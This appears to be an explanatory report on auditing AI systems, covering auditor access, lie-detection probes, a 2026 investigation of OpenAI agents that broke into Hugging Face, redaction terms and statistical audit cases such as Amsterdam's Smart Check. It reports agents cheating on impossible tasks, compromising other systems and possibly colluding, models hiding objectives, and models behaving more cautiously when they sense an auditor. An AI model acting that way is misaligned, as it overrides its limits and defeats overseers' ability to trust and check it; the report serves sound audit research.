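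In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer changed but the model's confidence looked the same. A probe given only the final answer did no better than guessing, with an area under the curve of about 0.50, however many queries were used. On average, access to the raw score raised the area by 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, closest to the input, added another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further gain.

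Detection is still weak at a total of roughly 0.69. More simply, the benefits office can let the auditor run version 3 on a machine that the developer doesn't control. The auditor can then compare version 3's hash with that of the version in use and re-run claims from the log.

The lie-detection task used real language models that were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the area under the curve on average, and each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less.

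| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Having 30 times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing layer. How well extra transcripts substituted for hidden layers also depended on the model, and on Mistral they could replace them fully. With only the text of the reply, the score ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule that suits one model may be too strict or too lax for another.

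The probes were poor at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Llama's probe scored 0.49, no better than guessing, on lies in which a model picks a different answer because the user seems to intend harm. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned signs of being told to lie rather than signs of lying. A real auditor won't have labelled examples of the lies that matter most, so 0.67 is probably a better estimate than 0.99 of how well the probes would work in an audit.

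These simulations can't set a legal minimum for access. The classifiers took only five inputs, and the best published results come from choosing the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates them. On the other hand, a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources. The language-model task covered a single goal and used benchmark data, and no probe received training data or weights. The simulations still support the general lesson that an auditor without white-box access should negotiate for more queries and computing power, and check whether these can replace that access for the question at hand.

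In a 2025 auditing game cited by Goyal and colleagues, Marks and colleagues tested whether outsiders could find an objective that a developer had deliberately hidden in a language model. Three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a fourth team that could only query the model did not. If exactly one team had failed by chance, it would have been the query-only team a quarter of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

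### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk and colleagues published the terms of their investigation along with their findings.

| Term | What the researchers got |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
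| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026, which OpenAI chose |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts with raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board |
| Systems | No direct access to OpenAI's data; they could request more |
| Model | No queries to the main model involved |
| People | Detailed conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
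| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms |

The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The audit found that the test did contribute, because its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agreement excluded the matching question of how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour, so a reader could easily blame the test more than the company.

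The agreement also excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The dates also mattered, because OpenAI has said that related activity began in May and that agents continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

More time and data improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the researchers reported gaps, it invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test whether the transcripts OpenAI had chosen were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents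 behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The investigators' other access did not make up for the missing model. They could read what the agents wrote, but they could not change an instruction and run the main model again. That kind of test overturned Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents. OpenAI stated that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but OpenAI could perhaps have let the investigators run it on an isolated machine.

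Because the visits were short, the researchers also had to rely on AI for most of the reading. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale gives the lowest grade to tools that share a model with the audited system.

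Critics of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected more to its terms than to the work itself. They called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow. One argued that the report was not independent in any sense, since OpenAI could redact it, withdraw the free credits or decline to invite the researchers next time. This reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes, required by law if companies won't grant it. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more evidence.

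Wijk and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected their judgement calls as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and think the investigation set an excellent precedent.

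The critics are right that an investigation that depends on the company's invitation can't replace one that outsiders have a right to conduct. But calling this one "not independent in any sense" goes too far, because the researchers took no fee, pressed for better data and published a long list of what they could not check. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, the period that nearly all the transcripts cover, but it provides no evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

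### Protecting secrets without hiding the findings

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used ordinary queries to infer features of a model, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation. An outsider who learns how a company trains its models could also take that knowledge to a rival.

Some safeguards barely hinder the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only on site, to part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The benefits office could let two auditors see claimants' names and give the rest of the team case numbers.

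Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This is riskier, because the auditor can't check what the summary leaves out. An auditor who accepts such summaries should at least choose the model and compare a sample of them with the originals.

Other proposals could weaken the audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the measures under discussion include having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A company observer would discourage staff from speaking freely. The second measure seems more reasonable, although it would tie up scarce experts.

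The hardest point to settle is what evaluators may publish, because the facts a company most wants to protect can be the ones that show how dangerous a model is. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, even though both had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial freedom in September.

The terms of METR's work vary widely. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication as a notice, not a request for approval.

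Anthropic went further on access in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

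Even when an auditor has deep access, the public may get little evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study by METR of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on models, computing power and staffing, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

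Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could disclose this because METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know which conclusions they have to take METR's word for.

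A company can have the right to redact a review without controlling its conclusions. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the company's report, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review. In the published review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about an early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed.

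An auditor should insist on the right to describe each redaction in general terms, and someone outside the company should see the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) does part of this by comparing the unredacted report with the public one and judging the redactions against four criteria. The invented city's auditor could read the full version.

### Access terms in the EU code of practice

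Most of these arrangements are private contracts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out common terms for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The access terms are in the chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most advanced models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

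Under the code, developers give evaluation teams enough access, information, time and computing power to do their work. Where appropriate, this includes the model's activations and raw reasoning, details of its training data, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators normally take part before release. A developer can proceed without them if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

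After release, the developer gives a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable released versions, the model's reasoning where available, and the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. It can provide this access through an online interface, on its own premises or hardware, or by letting anyone download the model. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

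These terms would have helped more with a test of GPT-5.6 Sol than with the Hugging Face investigation, because they focus on models that a company puts on the market. They also rely on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which a cautious company can read narrowly. The code is mainly about evaluating models, so it gives an outsider little help with questions about management or staff.

### Matching the question to the access

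The easiest way to settle a disagreement about access is to start from the question the audit is meant to answer. The entries below list the minimum access an auditor is likely to need, and some are based on a single experiment.

| Audit question | Least access that can answer it | Why less is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the system flag one group more often? | Black-box access with enough queries, or the log with each claimant's group | A few queries give too wide a margin of error |
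| Does it wrongly flag one group more often? | The log, and a sample of cases that someone has checked | Flags alone don't show which ones were wrong |
| Are these the model's real responses? | The auditor's own copy of the version in use | In simulation, final answers gave no sign of substitution |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | Black-box access to a version without them | A refusal conceals ability |
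| Is a language model telling a familiar kind of lie? | One hidden layer, or thousands of labelled transcripts | A few replies alone give a weaker result |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Probably weights and training data | The one team limited to queries failed to find it |
| What happened in an incident? | All the relevant records, and a way to check that they are complete | The company may have selected the records |
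| Why did the model do it? | Permission to re-run the model involved with changes | Its written reasoning may leave out the cause |
| Do staff follow the operating procedure? | Logs, case files and private interviews | The written procedure shows only what should happen |
| Does the company follow its own safety policy? | Internal documents, decision records and interviews | Tests of a model don't show how managers made decisions |

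## Testing the system and reporting the findings

The invented city's auditor now has a contract, an agreed scope and a copy of version 3. The auditor still has to turn the office's claims into tests, run them, and report the results so that someone else can check them.

### Turning claims into tests

The auditor first rewrites each claim so that some possible result would contradict it.

| The office's claim | Testable statement (invented) | What would contradict it |
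| --- | --- | --- |
| "The system rarely flags honest people" | Version 3 flagged no more than 6% of the honest claims received in March | A sample whose whole margin of error lies above 6% |
| "A caseworker checks every flag" | Every accusation made over a March claim rests on an outside document dated before the accusation | One accusation without such a document |
| "Claimants can answer before we decide" | Every accused claimant received a letter at their current address 30 days before the decision | One letter sent to an old address |

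The auditor should write down these statements, the measures and the sample sizes before seeing any results, a practice called pre-registration that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Suppose the auditor compares error rates for eight separate groups at 95% confidence. Even if the system treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. An auditor who picks the comparisons after seeing the results could report a false alarm as a real problem or leave a real problem out.

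Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. Auditors can do this and still pre-register their tests, as long as the report separates the planned tests from those added later.

### Drawing cases and finding the right answers

The auditor draws claims at random from the mailroom's register, because a sample that the office picks can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the office made 100 accusations and hands over only the 80 closed files because the other 20 are still in dispute. If 10% of the closed accusations and 60% of the disputed ones are wrong, the error rate across all 100 is 20%, but the auditor will find 10%. Comparing the sample with the full list would show that the disputed cases are missing.

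Random samples also cover people whom the system does not flag. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a simple risk profile to help choose which students to check for wrongly claimed grants. The profile contributed to indirect discrimination, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed random samples of students from 2014 and 2017 for its report on the profile. The 2025 paper adds a method that searches for groups with unusual results when an agency holds no data on characteristics such as ethnicity. Someone still has to establish who is in any group it finds and whether the difference is unjustified.

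Reviewers then have to judge each sampled claim without seeing the system's flag. When fraud is rare, small mistakes at this stage can greatly distort the results. Suppose reviewers re-judged the whole month and found all 100 real frauds, but also wrongly called 99 honest claims (1%) fraudulent. Version 3 flags 90 of the real frauds and about five of those 99 claims, so its measured sensitivity would be about 48% (95 of 199) instead of 90%.

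Having two reviewers judge each claim separately helps, but their overall agreement rate can be high by chance alone. Two people who each called a random 1% of claims fraudulent would agree on about 98% of all claims. The auditor should report how often the reviewers agreed on the claims that at least one of them called fraudulent, and send the disagreements to a third person.

### Testing the whole chain

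The auditor follows some claims from the mailroom to the final letter to find any that disappeared on the way. The auditor also traces some accusations back to the original claim form to find any that are unsupported, including those that the case-management software attached to the wrong person.

The same files show whether staff followed the operating procedure. The log might show that a second caseworker signed 30 accusations in four minutes, which is too fast for anyone to have read them. Auditors can then interview staff to find out why. The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms count interviews and tests as audit evidence, alongside documents and databases.

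Research offers few models for this kind of audit. In the August 2026 scoping review by Davis and colleagues, about two thirds of the 58 documents only propose an approach. Only 26 use the word "auditor", and they usually don't give the auditor's position or qualifications. Most of the audits have no external, independent auditor, and nearly three quarters work from inside the organisation. On average, three different roles share the auditing, so it is often unclear who is responsible for the conclusion.

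Davis and colleagues also found that the audits covered 33 qualities and that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Some documents are presented as covering a system but test only its model, such as one on melanoma classifiers that reports sensitivity and similar figures. The review drew mainly on academic databases and excluded ISO standards, so commercial practice may be better than these findings suggest.

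### A hiring tool with too few applicants

A small sample can make even a properly conducted audit inconclusive. Suppose a hiring tool selects 200 of 500 applicants in one group (40%) and 15 of 50 in another (30%). The impact ratio is the second rate divided by the first, or 0.75.

New York City's hiring-audit law requires auditors to calculate this ratio, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't settle whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, a common American benchmark that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of discrimination.

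But if the tool had selected five more people from the smaller group, the two rates would have been equal. The usual way to measure this uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/15 − 1/50 + 1/200 − 1/500) ≈ 0.223

Multiplying and dividing 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.223), or about 1.55, gives a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.16. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) derives an approximation that applies to the ratio itself, which would give about 0.42 to 1.08. Either way, the data are consistent both with the tool selecting people from the smaller group half as often and with no difference, so the audit can't settle whether the tool treats the groups differently.

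More data would help only if they included more people from the smaller group. If the selection rates stayed the same:

| Applicants in the smaller group | In the larger group | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 500 | 0.48 to 1.16 |
| 50 | Unlimited | 0.49 to 1.15 |
| 126 | 500 | Just below 1 at the top |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| About 2,300 | About 23,000 | Just below 0.80 at the top |

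With 126 applicants in the smaller group, an audit would still miss a real gap of this size about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 310 applicants in that group. An employer with 50 such applicants a year could wait six years to reach that number, or pool its data with other employers that use the same version of the tool. Pooling would show how the tool performs across employers but could hide one employer that uses it badly.

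*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that the rule is not an appropriate statistical test, and this example supports that. Significance tests have the opposite weakness. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) points out that with thousands of applicants, even minor differences become statistically significant. Reporting the ratio with its interval avoids both problems.

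Even a precise ratio doesn't show whether the tool is fair. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that the ratio is convenient because it doesn't require establishing who was qualified. For the same reason, it can't show whether a tool picks the wrong people from both groups at equal rates. An auditor could have recruiters judge a sample of rejected applicants without seeing the tool's decisions. They could also run all 550 applications through the tool twice, changing only the details that reveal an applicant's group. This second test would work even with few applicants, but it would miss bias based on unchanged details, such as the languages an applicant speaks.

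### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check welfare system more carefully than most cities would, but the test results did not hold up in live use. The model scored each welfare application and flagged those above 0.56 for investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. It used 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

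Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
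| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show worse treatment of non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows worse treatment of Dutch applicants. No model could have equalised all the rows, because the share of applications that warranted investigation differed between the groups. In these figures, it was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear an equal share of wrongful investigations.

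Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the caseworkers made the opposite mistakes to the system, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had warranted investigation and more weight to those whose cases had not. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants nearly vanished, although a gap between parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city therefore stated on the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive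 characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

In the mid-2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and both claims failed. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The system may have flagged too many people because its threshold was suited to the training data and probably too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks raising the threshold would have solved this problem, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

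Chance may account for some of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the method used for the hiring tool would give the ratio of 1.22 an interval from about 0.92 to 1.61. The gap would be clearly more than chance only if the model had wrongly flagged about 18% of the men or more. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating, and wanted about 12 more months of testing.

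Pulitzer Center and Lighthouse Reports also disagree about whether the pilot included a proper comparison between the model and caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison with caseworkers uses figures from an earlier period.

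Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, an advisory council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

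Stopping was reasonable even if the bias was partly due to chance, because the model had failed at its main task of reducing investigations. But the city went back to caseworkers whose own bias it had measured and not corrected. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

Outsiders could check much of this because the city cooperated. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent code, which the city ran on the real data, returning only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have made up the numbers, though they saw no sign of this. More worryingly, the city could not reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets. Saving the list of cases in each set would have prevented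 this.

### Tests that the system has already seen

A model can do well on a test because its developer trained it on the answers. The simplest check is to write new cases of the same kind. If version 3 of a model catches 58 of 60 planted frauds from an old test file but only 41 of 60 new ones, the old file no longer measures how well the model finds fraud.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to agree not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test cases without consent. They also suggest adding canary data to the test files, such as a string of characters that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the string, it has probably trained on the file. A model that can't complete it may still have seen the cases.

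General-purpose models may also behave differently when an auditor is testing them. In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do, so auditors can't detect the problem by reading the reasoning.

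Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when there is no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor needs both kinds of evidence, because ordinary use shows how often common errors occur and constructed tests can provoke rare ones. In the benefits office, the auditor could re-run real letters from the log, with nothing in the instructions to suggest an audit, and compare the summaries with those from the constructed tests.

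Staff also change their behaviour when they know about an audit. If caseworkers cleared 60% of flags in the two months before the office announced the audit and 84% afterwards, the earlier figure is the better guide to how they normally work.

### Letting the office correct the draft

The engagement letter lets the office point out factual errors in the draft. For example, the office might show that version 3 ran with a different threshold for the last week of March, or produce a document missing from a case file. The auditor should check such evidence and correct the draft. If the office merely asks to change "wrongly accused" to "incorrectly processed", the auditor can refuse.

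Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's responses where appropriate, so that readers can see each objection and how the auditor dealt with it. Remaining disputes could go to arbitration, as long as this doesn't delay the whole audit. The EU's rules for platform audits, as reproduced on Eurlexa, also provide for an agreed procedure to resolve disputes between the company and its auditor.

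### What the report contains

The report should make clear what the auditor examined, what they could not see, and when the findings will stop being valid.

| Part | The auditor's entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Version 3, the caseworkers and the letters at both branches, for claims received in March |
| Exclusions | The training data, because the developer refused to share it |
| Access received | A copy of version 3, the full log, all the case files requested and private interviews with 14 caseworkers |
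| Method | Claims drawn at random from the mailroom's register. Two reviewers judged each one without seeing the flag. An appendix lists the tests planned in advance and those added later |
| Critical finding | The southern branch wrongly accused about 100 honest people |
| Serious finding | The office sent some letters to old addresses, so those claimants could not reply in time |
| Minor finding | The register of known errors gives no dates for fixes |
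| Confidence | High for the three findings. Low for the rate of missed fraud, because the sample contained few frauds |
| Recommendations | Withdraw the southern accusations until someone new has reviewed them. Confirm each address before writing |
| Expiry | When the version, threshold or use of the flags changes, or after 12 months, whichever comes first |
| The office's response | Accepts all three findings. Will move two caseworkers to the southern branch by 1 September |
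| Re-check | The auditor will examine 60 new accusations from the southern branch on 1 December |

The report should rate severity and confidence separately, because a finding can be severe but uncertain. The auditor should define the severity grades before testing, by how badly an error hurts someone, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. Otherwise the office may argue during the correction period that a critical finding is only serious.

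The entry on exclusions should give reasons, because a company refusing access is different from a company not having the data. If a company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as established auditing standards allow, so that the refusal counts against the company's claim.

Published evaluations of AI models have often omitted details of the evaluators' access and independence. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, released between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven gave any information about the evaluators' access or resources, and only three about how the organisation had chosen or paid them. None covered either subject thoroughly. The scores measured what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. Some later reports disclose more. The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents, for example,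 published its terms in detail.

Different audiences may need different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publish a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. In the invented city, the public version would keep every finding and its grade.

### When findings expire

Smart Check shows why a finding needs an expiry date. Its page in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists the advantages that the pilot contradicted. If the page had stated that these claims held only until the first live results, the city would have had to withdraw them in 2023.

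Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. An auditor might review management once or twice a year, review new versions and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. The EU's rules for platform audits (also on EUR-Lex) require each audited period to start no later than the end of the previous one, so a company can't choose a quiet quarter for its audit and leave the rest of the year unexamined.

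An update doesn't always require a full new audit. Suppose the developer releases version 4 and the auditor runs the old and new versions on March's 10,000 claims. If the versions disagree on 150 claims, any difference in their errors must come from those 150. Judging them at 40 minutes each would take 100 hours. The result would apply only to claims like March's, so the auditor would still need a fresh sample if the claimants had changed too.

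### Pass or fail, or graded findings

A pass or fail verdict is easy to understand and hard for the audited body to misrepresent. It also forces a decision about whether to keep using the system. Of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed, 34.5% produce pass or fail results or similar categories, and only 19% produce an audit summary or report.

A single pass-or-fail cut-off treats nearly identical results as opposites and hides the margin of error. Suppose an office passes if its system flags no more than 6% of a sample of 750 honest claims. A system with a true rate of 5% would fail about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of 7% would pass about one time in six. A pass-or-fail result also gives an office no reason to improve from 5.9% to 3%, and an office that fails doesn't learn from it what to fix.

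Existing laws combine the two approaches. The auditor of a large platform in the EU reaches one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, auditors must use a fixed template, which makes it easier to compare companies. In Illinois, the auditor must state whether the AI developer has substantially complied with the law and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements, according to Levi and colleagues. The word "substantially" gives the auditor considerable discretion, so a developer could pass despite a serious lapse that the auditor considers isolated.

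The benefits office needs graded findings and firm limits. The auditor would report whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. Certain results, such as accusations without outside evidence, would require the office to suspend the system regardless of the other findings. These limits should be few and set in advance, because an auditor who can shut down a system for any fault will face pressure not to find faults.

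The hiring tool's ratio would count as undecided, which is more accurate than a pass or a fail. But an organisation with something to hide might be glad to leave the result undecided, so the report should specify how many more cases are needed to decide it, who must collect them and by when.

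## Specifying the government agency that oversees audits

The auditor can tell the benefits office how many more cases it has to collect, but can't make it collect them. Someone else has to enforce that requirement and notice when the auditor does poor work. A government agency usually does both, and how well it can do them depends largely on the law that creates it.

### What the founding law has to settle

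Suppose the invented city's state sets up an agency to oversee audits of 300 AI systems in public offices. The law creating the agency has to settle eight points.

| Point | What the law could say (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Mandate | The agency licenses auditors, re-checks their work and may audit any system itself. It has no duty to promote AI |
| Documents and entry | Offices, developers and auditors must hand over records within ten working days. Inspectors may enter offices without notice and re-run saved cases |
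| Suspension | The agency may stop one use of a system for up to 30 days. A longer stop needs a court's approval |
| Staff and pay | The agency may pay more than civil service rates. Nobody inspects a company they worked for in the past two years |
| Funding | A levy on the overseen offices, which the law fixes for five years at a time |
| Head | The legislature appoints the head for one six-year term and can dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity, with published reasons |
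| Publication | The agency publishes every report within 60 days, along with the number of draft findings it removed and why |
| Appeal | An office has 30 days to appeal to a tribunal. The finding stays public in the meantime, marked as disputed |

The power to suspend is the hardest to design. An agency that can only switch off a whole system will rarely do it, because switching it off also has drawbacks. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), stopping an algorithm like this leaves staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. A narrower order is easier to use. For example, the invented agency could forbid the southern branch to accuse anyone based on a flag, while letting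 both branches continue to receive flags.

### How far the same staff can stretch

An agency can audit systems itself, license private auditors and inspect their work, or only receive reports. Suppose an agency has 12 inspectors, who together work 18,000 hours a year. A full audit takes 1,200 hours, re-judging 150 claims from someone else's audit takes 100 hours, and reading a report takes 10 hours.

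| Role | Systems covered in a year | Strength | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits systems itself | 15, so each waits 20 years | No client to please | Most systems never get an audit |
| Inspects private auditors | 180, so each waits 20 months | Wide coverage, and a measure of the auditors' accuracy | The audit industry or its political allies weaken the inspections |
| Receives reports | All 300, with 15,000 hours to spare | Cheap and quick to set up | Sees only what others choose or have to report |

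The hours are made up, but the ratios between them are probably not far off.

### Public audit offices

Most countries already have an office that audits government spending, and some of these offices now audit algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit is one of the most experienced. The Government Accounts Act 2016 sets its tasks, and the court publishes the results of its audit on the third Wednesday in May each year, according to its *Accountability audit and state of central government accounts*. The fixed date prevents ministers from delaying a bad result until after an election.

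In 2021, the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own list of basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it then picked nine algorithms in current use, favouring those with a large effect on people and a high risk of misuse. Three met every requirement, including the system that decides whether someone is medically fit to drive, while the other six did not. Because the court looked for risky cases, these results don't show what share of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

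Most of the faults were ordinary. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office that checks passport photographs had outsourced its algorithm and could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in their system for predicting where and when crime was likely.

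The minister responsible for digital government acted at once. The court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. It can recommend changes and tell parliament about them, but it can't order the police to do anything.

*Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the May 2026 report on the justice ministry by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), covers a police system called iTrechter. The system analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras and flags vehicles that match a profile of criminal behaviour. Officers then decide which vehicles to stop. The court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year.

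But the police had never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. The motorway team that the court studied did not record the outcomes of the system's hits, so nobody can say what share were right. In written answers to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the court added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, and that for about half of the profiles it examined they had not explicitly justified their need for the personal data. In 2022 the court had criticised the police for not checking a different algorithm for bias, and four years later they were running this one with much the same gap.

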